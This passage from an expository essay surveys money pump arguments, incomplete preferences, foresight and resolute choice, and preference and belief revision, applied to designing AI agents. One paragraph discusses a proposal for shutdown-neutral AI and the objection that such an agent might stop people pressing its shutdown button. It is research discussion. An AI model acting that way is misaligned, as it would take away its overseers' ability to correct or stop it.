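Another critic considered completeness a reasonable requirement and asked for an example of a capable, useful AI system with preferential gaps. In reply, a commenter suggested a system for which ranking every pair of options takes too many resources, and one that learns human values along with the gaps in them. A third suggestion was a system that developers train to do nothing in situations unlike those in its training. In such situations, it would keep whatever it had, refusing both a swap and its reverse.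 All three systems are hypothetical, but a developer might have reason to build any of them.

### Petersen's results

Petersen, in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves more general results than the two-job case, for a related rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each choice, an agent following this rule considers the plans that are acceptable to it now, and picks any that was not worse than another of those plans at an earlier stage. The results cover agents whose preferences may have gaps but contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. For example, they exclude an agent that prefers A to B but is indifferent between B and C and between C and A.

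Petersen first shows that if such an agent knows what each choice leads to, its preferences can never compel it to accept a sure loss, even if it does not look ahead. It might still stumble into a loss that its preferences merely permit, as in the two-job case. To rule this out, the agent has to plan. The proofs cover three ways of planning:

- The agent makes a fresh plan at every step. Dynamic Strong Maximality then protects it if it knows what each choice leads to. It also protects the agent under uncertainty, as long as the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.
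- The agent uses foresight, reasoning back from the last choice. It then needs no such condition on the probabilities. However, foresight is not enough if the agent uses a simpler rule that ignores how plans compared at earlier stages.
- The agent makes a resolute choice, which means that it adopts a plan at the start and keeps to it. Since it never adopts a dominated plan, it never carries one out.

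These proofs undermine the first step of the coherence argument, because the agents they describe avoid dominated strategies without complete preferences. A defender could still argue that the rule makes the agent act as if its preferences were complete. Suppose Yudkowsky's administrator, Robert, has no fixed view on how to weigh the lives of 10-year-olds against those of 70-year-olds. If he wastes no money, his spending will still fit some relative weight, since otherwise he could save more people in one group without losing any in the other. An observer who saw only one budget could not distinguish him from someone with complete preferences.

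Petersen replies that one choice does not reveal a preference. A hungry and thirsty mule may be unable to compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking, an observer can predict which one it will reach. But it might walk to the other if it faced the same choice again, and an agent with a fixed ranking would not. Similarly, Robert might spend next year's budget in a way that fits a different weight.

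An agent that discovers new options over time has less freedom, because it must avoid settling for anything worse than an option it has already passed up. Petersen proves that this constraint never removes all of the agent's freedom. Suppose an agent ranks jobs within each of three cities but never ranks jobs in different cities against each other. However many choices it faces, it will still be free to choose among at least three jobs, roughly the best in each city. The proof assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive and that chance events play no part.

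This matters for Thornley's proposal for making AI systems that do not resist shutdown. An agent with no preference between an early shutdown and a late one would have no reason to spend resources influencing the shutdown button. The AI researcher John Wentworth objected that the agent's actual behaviour is what counts. If it happened to choose a plan in which nobody presses the button, it might then protect that plan by stopping people from pressing it. Petersen agreed that preferential gaps are not enough to prevent this, but said Thornley's proposal places further requirements on the agent.

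### Would the agent gain by completing its preferences?

Wentworth once held that agents with incomplete preferences need not pursue dominated strategies, but Nate Soares, another AI researcher, persuaded him otherwise. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell argue that such an agent can do better, even by its original preferences, if it adds the missing preferences.

In their example, John and David must share a pizza, and each can veto any exchange. John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy. David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. As a pair they prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but have no preference between anchovy and either of the others. If they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, John vetoes the exchange. If they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, David vetoes it. They can therefore miss the chance to trade mushroom for anchovy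 and then anchovy for pepperoni, which would leave them with a pizza they both prefer to mushroom.

To avoid this, they sign a contract before any offers arrive. With some probability John gives up his veto on moving from mushroom to anchovy, and with some probability David gives up his on moving from anchovy to pepperoni. They set the probabilities so that they end up with anchovy as often as they would without the contract. Suppose they would otherwise have mushroom on 40 evenings out of 100, anchovy on 40 and pepperoni on 20. The contract might move 10 evenings from mushroom to anchovy and 10 from anchovy to pepperoni. They would then expect 30 evenings of mushroom, 40 of anchovy and 30 of pepperoni, which they both prefer.

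Wentworth and Lorell claim that a similar contract is possible whenever an agent prefers B to A but does not rank some third option C against either. An agent with no such trio of options already behaves like a utility maximiser, so they conclude that avoiding dominated strategies implies maximising utility. They present this as an intuitive argument, not a rigorous proof, and list several problems. One is that John and David might disagree about which offers are likely, in which case there may be no pair of probabilities that suits them both. Another is that John and David ignore the future when they trade but plan for it carefully when they sign the contract. Wentworth and Lorell answer that this makes sense if a designer or a training process sets the agent's preferences in advance.

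Thornley replies that the gain from the contract depends on the veto rule. John and David accept a trade only if it leads directly to something they both prefer. This protects them from the two-job pump, but can make them miss a sure gain. Suppose an agent with the ordinary Leeds offer can swap it for Lyon, and then swap Lyon for Leeds with an extra £100. Under the veto rule, it refuses the first swap and never gets the better Leeds offer. An agent following the Caprice Rule sees that it can get the better offer, so it makes the first swap and then takes either job. It has then already made the improvement that a contract would provide.

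An agent that cannot foresee the second swap may still miss the £100. But Thornley argues that the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences, since it does not know what it has missed. A designer who foresees the problem could change them, but this might not help. Suppose that in half of all cases, taking Lyon lets the agent swap later for a better Leeds offer, and in the other half, taking Leeds lets it swap later for a better Lyon offer. An agent that always starts with the same city, or tosses a coin, will make a dominated choice half the time. If the first kind of case made up 60% of the total, always starting with Lyon would reduce this to 40%. To reduce it further, the designer would have to give the agent foresight, and an agent with foresight can use the Caprice Rule.

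### Trades that the agent cannot foresee

Wentworth's main objection to the Caprice Rule is that even an agent that thinks ahead may not know which trades it will be offered. When John and David are offered anchovy, they do not know whether anyone will later offer pepperoni. Wentworth suspects the rule works mostly because the examples are small and everything in them is known in advance.

Thornley answers this by treating uncertain offers as gambles. Suppose the agent thinks that if it takes the Lyon job, it will have an even chance of later being able to swap it for the better Leeds offer. It can work out whether it would swap, and so how likely it is to end up with each job if it chooses Lyon now. If it prefers this gamble to the ordinary Leeds job, it takes the gamble. If it has no preference between them, it may choose either.

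Another critic thought that the agent should always choose Lyon in this case, and take the better Leeds offer if it comes. If the offer comes, the agent gets a better job than the one it gave up. If it does not, the agent has the Lyon job, which it does not consider worse. The principle behind this objection is that an agent should prefer one gamble to another if it never yields a worse result and sometimes yields a better one. Thornley shows that with preferential gaps, this principle produces a cycle. A coin toss decides the result of each option:

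| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lyon | Lyon |
| 2 | Lyon with £100 less | Leeds with £100 more |
| 3 | Leeds | Leeds |
| 4 | Leeds with £100 less | Lyon with £100 more |

Option 1 is better than option 2 on heads, and the agent does not rank their results on tails, so by the principle it should prefer option 1. In the same way, it should prefer option 2 to option 3, option 3 to option 4, and option 4 to option 1. These preferences form a cycle, so a trader could pump an agent that followed the principle. The principle also lets very small chances settle large questions, since it would require the agent to give up one career for another for a one-in-a-thousand chance of the extra £100.

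Thornley's answer works for an agent that can assign probabilities to future offers, but it does not protect an agent from offers it never considered. Such an agent might give up the better Leeds offer for Lyon, then find that the Lyon job has fallen through and only the ordinary Leeds job is left. It would regret the swap, but an agent with complete preferences can also regret a choice when something unexpected happens.

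### Does every agent maximise some utility function?

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has made a different objection, which would apply even if the coherence argument were sound. He argues that any behaviour maximises some utility function if the function can apply to whole histories, including the agent's own actions. One such function assigns 1 to the history that the agent actually produces and 0 to every other. A robot that only twitches maximises a function of this kind, and so does an agent that pays $3 to end up where it started. Nobody could therefore predict whether an advanced AI system will seek power or resist being shut down just from knowing that it maximises utility in this sense. AI Impacts notes that the researcher Richard Ngo agrees with Shah and that Eric Drexler has made a related argument.

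The coherence argument therefore predicts nothing unless it restricts what the utility function can cover. If an agent wants a result that takes money to achieve, and does not care how it spends the money, then it loses by paying for trades that bring it back to where it started. Shah accepts that the argument has consequences for such an agent, but an AI system's intelligence alone does not show that it is one. AI Impacts disagrees with Shah's overall conclusion and argues that coherence arguments still imply a pressure towards goal-directed behaviour.

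The restriction also affects Thornley's case. No utility function over the two jobs represents the agent with the preferential gap, but some utility function over whole histories fits anything it does. Whether the agent "maximises utility" therefore depends on what the function ranges over. For a designer who wants to prevent losses, it is more useful to ask whether the agent has lost £100, because the answer does not depend on that choice.

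The second step of the coherence argument, that a capable system will not pursue dominated strategies, is also open to doubt. AI Impacts points out that an incoherent agent makes worse choices only in certain situations, which may never arise. Even when they do, an agent with cyclic preferences gets something it prefers at every trade. It may have no reason to change unless it or a developer also cares about the total loss.

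### What this means for the two designs

Global enforcement requires a designer to rank every pair of options, but an agent can be unexploitable without such a ranking, so the designer need not decide in advance how Leeds compares with Lyon. The designer could instead store several utility functions and have the agent reject any plan that another plan beats on all of them. The agent would then have to compare whole sequences of trades, and ten offers that it can accept or refuse allow 1,024 sequences. The designer must still remove any cycle that contains a strict preference, and the money pump for independence remains a separate problem. Credences are more constrained, because an agent that will buy or sell any bet at prices set by its credences is exploitable whenever they violate the probability axioms.

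Preferential gaps also complicate reactive repair. If the two-job pump worked on an agent, the agent would end up with its original job at £100 a year less, and the loss test would detect this from its ledger. But a rule that reverses the preference behind the latest trade couldn't fix the problem, because the agent had no preference between Lyon and Leeds. The repair could make it prefer Lyon, which would stop this pump but settle a question the designer may have left open on purpose. A smaller repair would leave the preferences unchanged and have the agent check its ledger before each trade, refusing any option worse than one it has already given up.

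## Can an agent escape by noticing the exploitation and stopping?

In 1986 the philosopher Frederic Schick replied to the money pump argument that a person who sees where the trades are leading can refuse the next one. Such a person, he wrote, "need not act as if he wore blinders" (quoted in Rabinowicz, *Money Pump with Foresight*). David Lewis granted the same point about Dutch books, observing that there are few dishonest bookmakers and that if you see one coming "you can refuse to do business with him" (quoted in Levy 2014, *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*). But he thought refusing did not settle the matter, because an agent open to a Dutch book has two contradictory opinions about the value of one transaction and still has both after it walks away.

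An agent that faces a money pump can quit, plan ahead, or change its preferences, but only changing its preferences is repair. The agent with the three-option cycle pays $1 each time to swap A for C, C for B and B for A. If it starts with A and quits after two trades, it has B, is $2 poorer, and would still pay the next trader for A. If it plans ahead, it works out where the offers lead before accepting any of them. If it comes to prefer A to C, it will refuse the first trade whoever offers it.

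### Planning ahead

An agent with foresight usually reasons by backward induction, working from the last choice to the first. Suppose the agent knows all three offers in advance and knows that the trader will leave as soon as the agent refuses one.

- At the third offer, it would have B and be $2 poorer. It would pay another $1 for A, which it prefers.
- At the second offer, accepting therefore means ending up with A and $3 poorer, while refusing means keeping C and being $1 poorer. It prefers C to A, so it would refuse.
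- At the first offer, accepting therefore means getting C for $1, and refusing means keeping A. It accepts.

The agent makes one trade, gets something it prefers, and stops. The philosopher Edward McClennen argued in 1990, and Rabinowicz in 1995, that foresight protects an agent in this way.

Two years later Rabinowicz found a way round the defence. The trader no longer leaves after a refusal but repeats the offer in the next round, for three rounds in all. The result then depends only on how many offers the agent accepts:

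| Offers accepted | Result |
|---|---|
| None | A, nothing paid |
| One | C, $1 poorer |
| Two | B, $2 poorer |
| Three | A, $3 poorer |

The agent prefers each result to the one in the row above. It also prefers the top row to the bottom one, since both leave it with A.

- In the third round, the agent would accept whatever it had, because one more trade moves it down a row.
- In the second round, if it had accepted the first offer, accepting again would lead to three trades and refusing would lead to two. It prefers three, so it would accept. If it had refused the first offer, the choice would be between two trades and one, and it would accept again.
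- In the first round, accepting therefore leads to three trades and refusing leads to two. It accepts.

The agent foresees every step and still pays $3 to keep A. Rabinowicz proves that the same thing happens with a cycle of any length and any number of rounds, as long as the payments never reverse the agent's preferences.

### Trust after a mistake

In *A Deluxe Money Pump*, Dougherty objects that this reasoning requires the agent to trust itself too much. To decide whether to refuse the first offer, the agent must predict what it would do afterwards. But if backward induction is correct, refusing would be a mistake, and an agent that has just made one mistake may expect to make more. After two mistakes in a row, it might reasonably conclude that it is prone to them.

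Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, accept the objection. Suppose the agent expects that if it accepted the first offer, it would then blunder and end up with C. It would rather refuse and end up with B, so accepting would be irrational. Its expectations are consistent because it expects to blunder only after an irrational move, and it escapes the pump by refusing.

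They therefore designed a pump in which every recommended move ends the dealing. The agent starts with A, and the trader announces three offers. The agent can accept only one:

1. Pay $1 and keep A.
2. Swap A for B at no charge.
3. Swap A for C at no charge.

At the third offer, the agent would take C, which it prefers to A. At the second, it would choose B now over C later. At the first, it can therefore either pay $1 for A or end up with B. It prefers A even at that price, so it pays. It could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

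The argument requires only that the agent trusts itself as long as it has made no mistake. Suppose refusing the first offer were rational. The agent would then still trust itself when it reached the second offer. It would accept that offer, since refusing would lead to C and it prefers B. Refusing the first offer would therefore lead to B, but the agent prefers paying $1 for A. So refusing the first offer would not be rational, contrary to the supposition.

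Gustafsson and Rabinowicz also extend the pump so that the agent loses over a million dollars. Suppose the agent would always pay one cent more for the option it prefers, however much it was already paying. The trader can then announce just over 100 million offers, the first of which is to keep A for $1,000,000.02. By the same reasoning, the agent accepts at once. Real agents are unlikely to have such steady preferences or to read such a list, but the example is still a problem for reactive repair. The whole loss comes in one trade, so a test that waits for a loss would detect the exploitation only after the agent had paid the million dollars.

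Dougherty has a different solution, which avoids backward induction. In the example, Jones prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate. She has a pint of each. A seller offers her a pint of strawberry for her vanilla and a little money, then chocolate for strawberry, then vanilla for chocolate. Accepting each offer makes her better off by her own preferences, whatever she does about the other two. If she accepts all three, she again has one pint of each, but less money.

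Dougherty concedes that this works only for goods that come in units, and only if the agent's preferences between flavours do not depend on how much she already has. It also assumes that accepting one offer does not cause her to accept or refuse another. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz doubt that anyone can guarantee this, since a choice now might make her less rational later.

### Keeping to a plan

McClennen recommended resolute choice, in which an agent picks an acceptable result from those it could reach and follows the plan that leads there, even at points where it would have chosen differently without the plan. A resolute agent could plan to refuse all three offers in Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's pump. It would then keep A when the trader offered C for free, although it prefers C to A.

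The commitment is essential. Gustafsson describes a naive planner, which picks an acceptable plan at each moment without considering whether it will follow through. Offered the original three trades, it may plan to make two and stop at B. When the third offer comes, it can no longer keep A for free, so its rule for choosing allows it to pay for A. It pays, which completes the pump.

Gustafsson's case against resolute choice rests on decision-tree separability, the principle that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. His pumps for independence rely on the same principle. Suppose two agents both have A, prefer C, and are offered C for free, but one of them decided earlier to refuse it. By Gustafsson's principle, that earlier decision cannot make refusing rational for one agent when it is irrational for the other. He also rejects a related escape, in which the agent says that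 it dislikes "paying for A when I could have kept it" more than simply paying for A. If there were no limit on how finely agents could divide outcomes, no sequence of choices would violate a requirement of rationality.

Rabinowicz reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. He regards resoluteness as a useful ability that varies between people and tends to weaken over longer periods. But he does not think rationality requires it, because whether a decision is rational depends on the agent's beliefs and values when it decides. He suggests instead that an agent should consider only the plans it expects to carry out.

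A designer can avoid part of this dispute, because a machine that sticks to a stored plan keeps its dollar whether or not philosophers would call it rational. Sticking to a plan may also be easier for a machine than for a person. On one version of McClennen's account, adopting a plan also changes how the agent later ranks its options. An agent that stopped preferring C to A for this reason would have come close to repairing its preferences, though only while the plan lasted.

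The designer still has to say which plan the agent should adopt. With cyclic preferences, every result is worse than some other result. Rabinowicz calls a cycle benign if the agent can still choose sensibly from the whole set of results, and vicious if it cannot. A resolute agent with a vicious cycle has no plan it can justify. Even with a benign cycle, the agent must know the offers in advance to plan for them.

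### Do the preferences deserve the blame?

In *Money Pumps and Diachronic Books* (2002), the philosopher Isaac Levi argued that money pumps do not show that cyclic preferences are irrational. In his view, an agent facing the first offer cannot choose to refuse all the later ones. It can only predict what it will do, so it never picks an option worse than another it has at the time. Levi compared the agent's payments to a tax on cyclic preferences. He likened changing preferences to avoid the tax to deciding that grapes out of reach are sour, and he doubted that there was any general answer to whether such a change was a good idea.

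Gustafsson agrees that paying at the first offer is reasonable given the agent's preferences, but he objects to the preferences themselves. Because they form a cycle, the agent cannot rely on itself to refuse every offer.

Levi did think that cyclic preferences are irrational, but for a reason that involves no trader. An agent choosing from all three options at once cannot justify any choice, because it prefers another option to each one. Levy describes a similar argument that Gustafsson made in 2013, in which Mr. S., the academic with cyclic preferences over three posts, makes a single choice from all three. He has no trades to foresee or refuse, but whichever post he takes, he prefers another. On this view, the money pump only illustrates a fault that the preferences already have.

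Levy answers that preferences between pairs need not settle a choice among three. In an example he takes from the philosopher John Broome, Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying home, and staying home to visiting Rome. He thinks it cowardly to stay home rather than go mountaineering, but cultured to choose Rome over mountaineering. If he can choose any of the three, he may happily go to Rome. Mr. S. could likewise pick a post at random, or judge the three together on some other basis.

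This is a good answer to the single choice among three options, but it does not protect an agent from a trader. As Rabinowicz points out, an agent in his pump compares only two results at a time. It loses its money even if it could have chosen well from the full set.

Levi's comparison with a tax applies well to a designer, who can leave a preference cycle in place if changing it would cost more than the losses it is likely to cause.

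### Deciding one issue at a time

In *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, Rabinowicz (2014) argues that all these schemes depend on the agent deciding each issue separately. An agent with credences of 0.7 in rain and 0.5 in no rain will buy both tickets if it considers them one by one. It will refuse them as a bundle that costs $1.20 and always pays $1, even if its credences have not changed. Likewise, an agent that made one decision about a whole series of trades would never choose to pay for something it could have kept for free.

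On this view, Dutch books and money pumps can show only that the axioms protect an agent that will decide piecemeal, not that reason requires them unconditionally. Rabinowicz also reverses the usual ranking of the arguments, finding those from losses over time more compelling than those from simultaneous bets. An agent can fairly easily consider several bets together when they all arrive at once, but binding its future decisions is hard.

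Levi replied that an agent that ignores some of its options is already irrational, so the fault lies in deciding piecemeal, not in the preferences. Rabinowicz thinks this demands too much, because people always leave out some more detailed versions of their options, however carefully they deliberate.

The point applies to an agent built from parts that decide separately. Christensen's couple with the joint account lost money because their credences differed, and Rabinowicz shows that differing preferences can have the same effect. Suppose the couple owns a saloon car. The wife prefers a van to the saloon and the saloon to a hatchback, while the husband prefers the hatchback to the van. A dealer charges the wife $100 to swap the saloon for the van, then the husband $100 to swap the van for the hatchback, then the wife $100 to swap the hatchback for the saloon. The couple has its old car back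 and is $300 poorer, although neither spouse has cyclic preferences.

Modules that spend from one account can lose money in the same way. Making each module coherent would not prevent this, and a repair program that examined the modules one at a time would find nothing to fix. The designer would have to give the modules a common ranking or one component authority over all their trades.

An agent that works in separate sessions has a similar problem with its credences. Rabinowicz gives an example, due to Christensen, of someone who expects to become too sceptical. Adapted to sessions, it runs as follows. In the morning, the agent thinks there is a one-in-five chance that its credence in some claim will have dropped to a half by evening. It also thinks that if the drop happens, the claim will still have a three-in-four chance of being true. A bookmaker sells it two tickets at prices it considers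 fair:

- For $1, a ticket that pays $5 if the drop happens.
- For $15, a ticket that pays $20 if the claim is true, with a full refund if the drop does not happen.

The agent loses $1 whether or not there is a drop. If there is no drop, it loses $1 on the first ticket and gets back the $15 it paid for the second. If there is a drop, it makes $4 on the first ticket but loses $5 on the second, which it sells back for $10 in the evening session.

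The morning session can't escape by refusing both tickets because, as the philosopher Brian Skyrms pointed out, a persistent bookmaker will approach the evening session anyway. If the drop has happened, that session will sell a ticket on the claim for $10, whatever the morning session did. If the bookmaker sweetens each deal by a few cents, the morning session does better by accepting its two tickets than by refusing them.

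The morning session may have good reason to distrust the evening session, for instance if it knows that the evening session's records will lack important evidence. Lowering its own credence to match the evening session's would prevent the loss but make its opinion worse. It would be better to preserve the evidence, or to let the morning session forbid the evening session from betting on that claim.

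### What a loss detector can miss

An agent has to remember its past trades to detect exploitation. The post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that the agent in the standard argument behaves as if each choice were its last. An agent that erased its record of trades every night could pay the same $3 every day. But remembering past trades is not enough, since the agents with foresight lose money while knowing exactly what is happening. The record helps only if the designer lets the agent use it to override or change a current preference. Gustafsson's separability principle forbids a rational agent to override a preference because of past trades, so a designer who allows such overrides has to reject the principle or accept that the agent will sometimes violate it.

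A detector that identifies bad traders is easy to defeat. If the agent stops dealing with each trader after one $3 round, 50 traders can still take $150. Three traders could also split a single round, each selling the agent something it prefers for $1. No single trader would have led it in a circle, so if the agent kept a separate ledger for each, every ledger would show one satisfactory purchase. The agent needs one ledger for all its dealings. If quitting were its only defense, it would have to stop trading altogether to be safe, including making trades that benefit it. Changing one preference to break the cycle protects it against every trader who relies on that cycle.

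Even with a single ledger, a test that checks only for the same goods and less money can still miss losses. In Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's pump, the test detects that the agent paid $1 to keep A, but only after the payment. If the designer runs the test before each trade, it blocks the payment. The agent then considers the second offer and swaps A for B because it expects to take C if it waits. The agent likes B less than A, but the test doesn't flag the swap because the agent paid nothing and has different goods.

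The test can miss violations of independence completely. In Gustafsson's second pump against Allais's preferences, an agent that does not look ahead lets the coin toss happen and then pays $2,000 to exchange whichever lottery it gets for one it prefers. It never returns to an earlier holding. The payment is wasted because the swaps, taken across both outcomes of the toss, leave the agent's overall chances unchanged. But the coin lands only one way, so the record of what happened covers only one of the two swaps. To detect the waste, someone would have to compare the agent's whole plan with the alternatives before the toss.

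A ledger of completed trades also omits the offers an agent refused. Rabinowicz describes a trader who pays the agent to go round its preference cycle, swapping each option for one it likes less. With the three options here, the trader offers B and $1 for A, then C and another $1 for B, then A and a third dollar for C, and leaves if the agent refuses. An agent that accepted all three offers would end up with A and $3 more. But it would refuse the third because it prefers C to A. Knowing this, it would refuse the second because it prefers B to C. It therefore refuses the first, because it prefers A to B.

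Unlike Gustafsson, Rabinowicz suggested in 2014 that forgoing a sure gain might be as bad as accepting a sure loss. Whichever view is right, the agent misses out on $3 because its preferences are cyclic. A detector could find the cause only if it recorded the offers the agent refused and worked out what would have happened if the agent had accepted them.

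## Which preference or belief should be changed?

An agent that finds it has paid $3 to end up where it started can tell that at least one preference in the cycle has to change, but the loss does not show which one. Equally small repairs may lead to very different results. Alechina, Liu and Logan, in *Efficient minimal preference change*, give the example of Alice, who likes apples best, then pears, then oranges, then bananas. She learns that bananas are far healthier than apples and comes to prefer them. To avoid a cycle, she has to give up her old preference for apples over bananas, along with at least two others that imply it. She could give up her preferences for pears and oranges over bananas, which would put bananas first. Or she could give up her preferences for apples over pears and oranges, which would put pears first and bananas third, just above apples.

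### Minimal change in beliefs

Philosophers and computer scientists have studied this kind of choice mostly for beliefs. The dominant theory is AGM, which takes its name from the initials of Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It treats an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences, together with everything that follows from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes three kinds of change:

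- Expansion adds a belief and removes nothing.
- Contraction removes a belief, along with enough others that it no longer follows from what is left.
- Revision adds a belief and removes whatever contradicts it. An agent can do this by contracting to remove the new belief's negation, then expanding to add the new belief.

Contraction requires choosing which belief to give up. Someone who believes that a café opens on every public holiday, and that Monday is a public holiday, also believes that it will open on Monday. If they find it closed, they have to give up one of the first two beliefs, and logic does not determine which. AGM ranks beliefs by entrenchment, and the agent gives up the less entrenched one. Gärdenfors thought that beliefs with more explanatory power should be more entrenched, so a scientist would usually give up a single factual claim before a law of nature.

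An agent's contractions satisfy AGM's full set of postulates exactly when some entrenchment ranking guides them. Like von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, this result describes a consistent way of choosing but does not supply the ranking. The postulates also do not guarantee that a repair will be small. When a new belief contradicts the old ones, they allow the agent to discard everything it believed and keep only the new belief. A designer who wants to prevent this must add a condition that protects beliefs unrelated to the conflict.

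AGM also has trouble with an agent that is already inconsistent. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so an agent that accepted all the consequences of its inconsistent beliefs would believe every sentence and have no basis for choosing which ones to give up. The solution is to use a belief base, a list of the beliefs that the agent holds independently of the others. The agent can then remove the most dispensable beliefs from the list until the rest are consistent. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson introduced this operation in 1991 and called it consolidation.

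The same problem arises with preferences. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, transitivity implies that each option is both better and worse than each of the others. A repair program therefore has to keep the agent's original preferences separate from those it has inferred.

Later repairs also depend on what a designer chooses to store. In an example from the encyclopedia, Abe believes that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Bob believes that the party will support the subsidy and that Smith will vote for it if and only if the party supports it. They agree about everything until they learn that the party will oppose the subsidy. Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob now expects her not to.

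### Minimal change in preferences

Hansson adapted AGM to preferences in the 1990s. Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, illustrates the approach with a diner who prefers an Afghan restaurant to a Bangladeshi one, and the Bangladeshi one to a Chinese one. After trying both menus, the diner comes to prefer Chinese food to Afghan. Three orders fit the new preference:

| New order | Pairwise comparisons changed |
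|---|---|
| Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi | Two |
| Bangladeshi, Chinese, Afghan | Two |
| Chinese, Bangladeshi, Afghan | Three |

Hansson's model minimizes the number of changed comparisons. This rules out the order with three changes but leaves the other two tied.

Grüne-Yanoff gives three reasons for changing as little as possible. Working out and making a change takes effort. An old preference may reflect reasoning the agent has since forgotten. Stable preferences are also part of a person's identity, and people need them to make long-term plans. But he accepts that a larger change is sometimes better. If the Afghan and Bangladeshi restaurants both have a Pakistani chef, the diner's reason for now preferring Chinese food to Afghan may also be a reason to prefer it to Bangladeshi.

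The size of a change also depends on what the designer counts. Suppose an agent ranks A, B, C and D in that order, then comes to prefer C to A. Moving A to just below C changes two pairwise comparisons, and moving it to the bottom changes three, but each repair changes only one utility. A designer who stores utilities could therefore regard the repairs as equally small, while one who stores pairwise preferences would regard the first as smaller. Grüne-Yanoff thinks it is better to count comparisons.

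A ranking of the preferences by importance can break ties. *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences* (Haret and Wallner, 2021) describes a procedure in which the agent starts with the new preference and all the old ones that do not form a cycle with it. The agent then goes through the remaining old preferences in order of importance, most important first, and keeps each one unless it would create a cycle. If the diner's preference for Afghan over Bangladeshi food is more important than the one for Bangladeshi over Chinese, the diner ends up ranking Chinese first, Afghan second and Bangladeshi third. If the two are equally important, the diner gives up both and no longer ranks the Bangladeshi restaurant against the others. Haret and Wallner show how to apply such a ranking consistently, but do not try to say which preferences should matter most.

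Their procedure always keeps the new preference. This makes sense when the agent has learned something, but a money pump can reveal a cycle that already existed. A closer model for that case is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls semi-revision, in which the agent may reject a new belief if the old beliefs that contradict it are more valuable.

### Repairing one cycle at a time

Even if every preference has a known strength, repairing each cycle separately can give a different result from repairing them all together. Suppose an agent has these five preferences, with strengths in brackets:

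- A over B (1.5)
- B over C (3)
- C over A (1)
- B over D (3)
- D over A (1)

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and also prefers B to D and D to A. These preferences form two cycles, both of which include A over B. Under reactive repair, the agent might drop the weakest preference in each cycle when a trader exposes it, first C over A and then D over A. Dropping only A over B would break both cycles.

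| Repair | Preferences dropped | Total strength dropped | Resulting order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest preference in each cycle | C over A, D over A | 2 | A, then B, then C and D |
| Cheapest repair overall | A over B | 1.5 | B, then C and D, then A |

Repairing each cycle separately ranks A first, while dropping the preference for A over B resolves both cycles and ranks A last. Each separate repair drops the weakest preference in its cycle, but the two dropped preferences together outweigh the preference for A over B. The argument for dropping A over B is that one mistake, rather than two, would explain both cycles. Someone could reply that the agent felt more strongly about A over B than about either of the preferences that dropping it would save.

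Global repair does not have a unique answer either. If the strengths are dollar amounts, a designer might look for the utilities whose differences match them with the least squared error. With A's utility set to 0, the best fit gives B 1.25 and C and D −0.375 each, which ranks B first, A second, and C and D tied for last.

In this example, the agent ends up with A on top whichever cycle a trader exposes first. In other cases, the outcome depends on the order. Suppose the agent prefers A to B (3), B to C (2), C to A (1), C to D (3) and D to B (3), with strengths in parentheses, and repairs a cycle by reversing its weakest preference.

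- If a trader exposes the cycle through A, B and C first, the agent reverses C over A. The cycle through B, C and D remains, so when a trader exposes that one, the agent reverses B over C. Its final order is A, C, D, B.
- If a trader exposes the cycle through B, C and D first, the agent reverses B over C. This breaks both cycles. C is now on top, above A and D, and B is at the bottom.

A trader selling A would therefore expose the cycle through A, B and C first, and a rival selling C would start with the other cycle. Neither would have to deceive the agent. The few dollars they made from the money pump might matter less than the agent's new ranking, which would affect everything it bought afterwards.

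One safeguard is to review earlier repairs after each new one. Once the agent has reversed its preference for B over C, it no longer needs its earlier reversal of C over A. If it undoes that earlier reversal, it gets the same result in either order. This would not help in the example with two cycles through A and B, because restoring either dropped preference would recreate a cycle.

Restoring old attitudes automatically can also be a mistake. Critics of AGM describe someone who reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then discovers that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. When a reliable source later confirms that she had a child, AGM's recovery postulate requires the reader to believe in both the son and the daughter again, although the novel was the only evidence for either. A repair program should therefore check that the reason for an old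 preference still holds before restoring it.

Alternatively, the agent could adapt Haret and Wallner's procedure, rebuilding its ranking from the strongest preference down whenever it detects a cycle. In the example with the two traders, it would keep the three preferences of strength 3, reject B over C, and keep C over A. C would rank highest whichever trader arrived first. But the agent would have to examine its whole list of preferences, including parts that no one had exploited, and the method does not always find the lowest-cost repair. With the two cycles through A and B, it leaves A ranked highest at a cost of 2.

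Alechina and colleagues found that the order of repairs can also make an agent give up more than it needs to. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, and therefore X to Z. To give up its preference for X over Z, it must also drop one of the other two, and it drops Y over Z. If it then has to give up X over Y, it has lost all three preferences. Had it dropped X over Y first, it would have lost only two. An agent that knows about both changes in advance can avoid this, but finding the smallest repair for several changes at once takes much more computation.

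### Repairing credences

Unlike preferences, beliefs can be more or less accurate, and an agent can use this to choose a repair. For the agent with credences of 0.7 in rain and 0.5 in no rain, the error is the sum of the squared distances between each credence and the truth, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one.

| Credences in rain and no rain | Error if it rains | Error if it does not |
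|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

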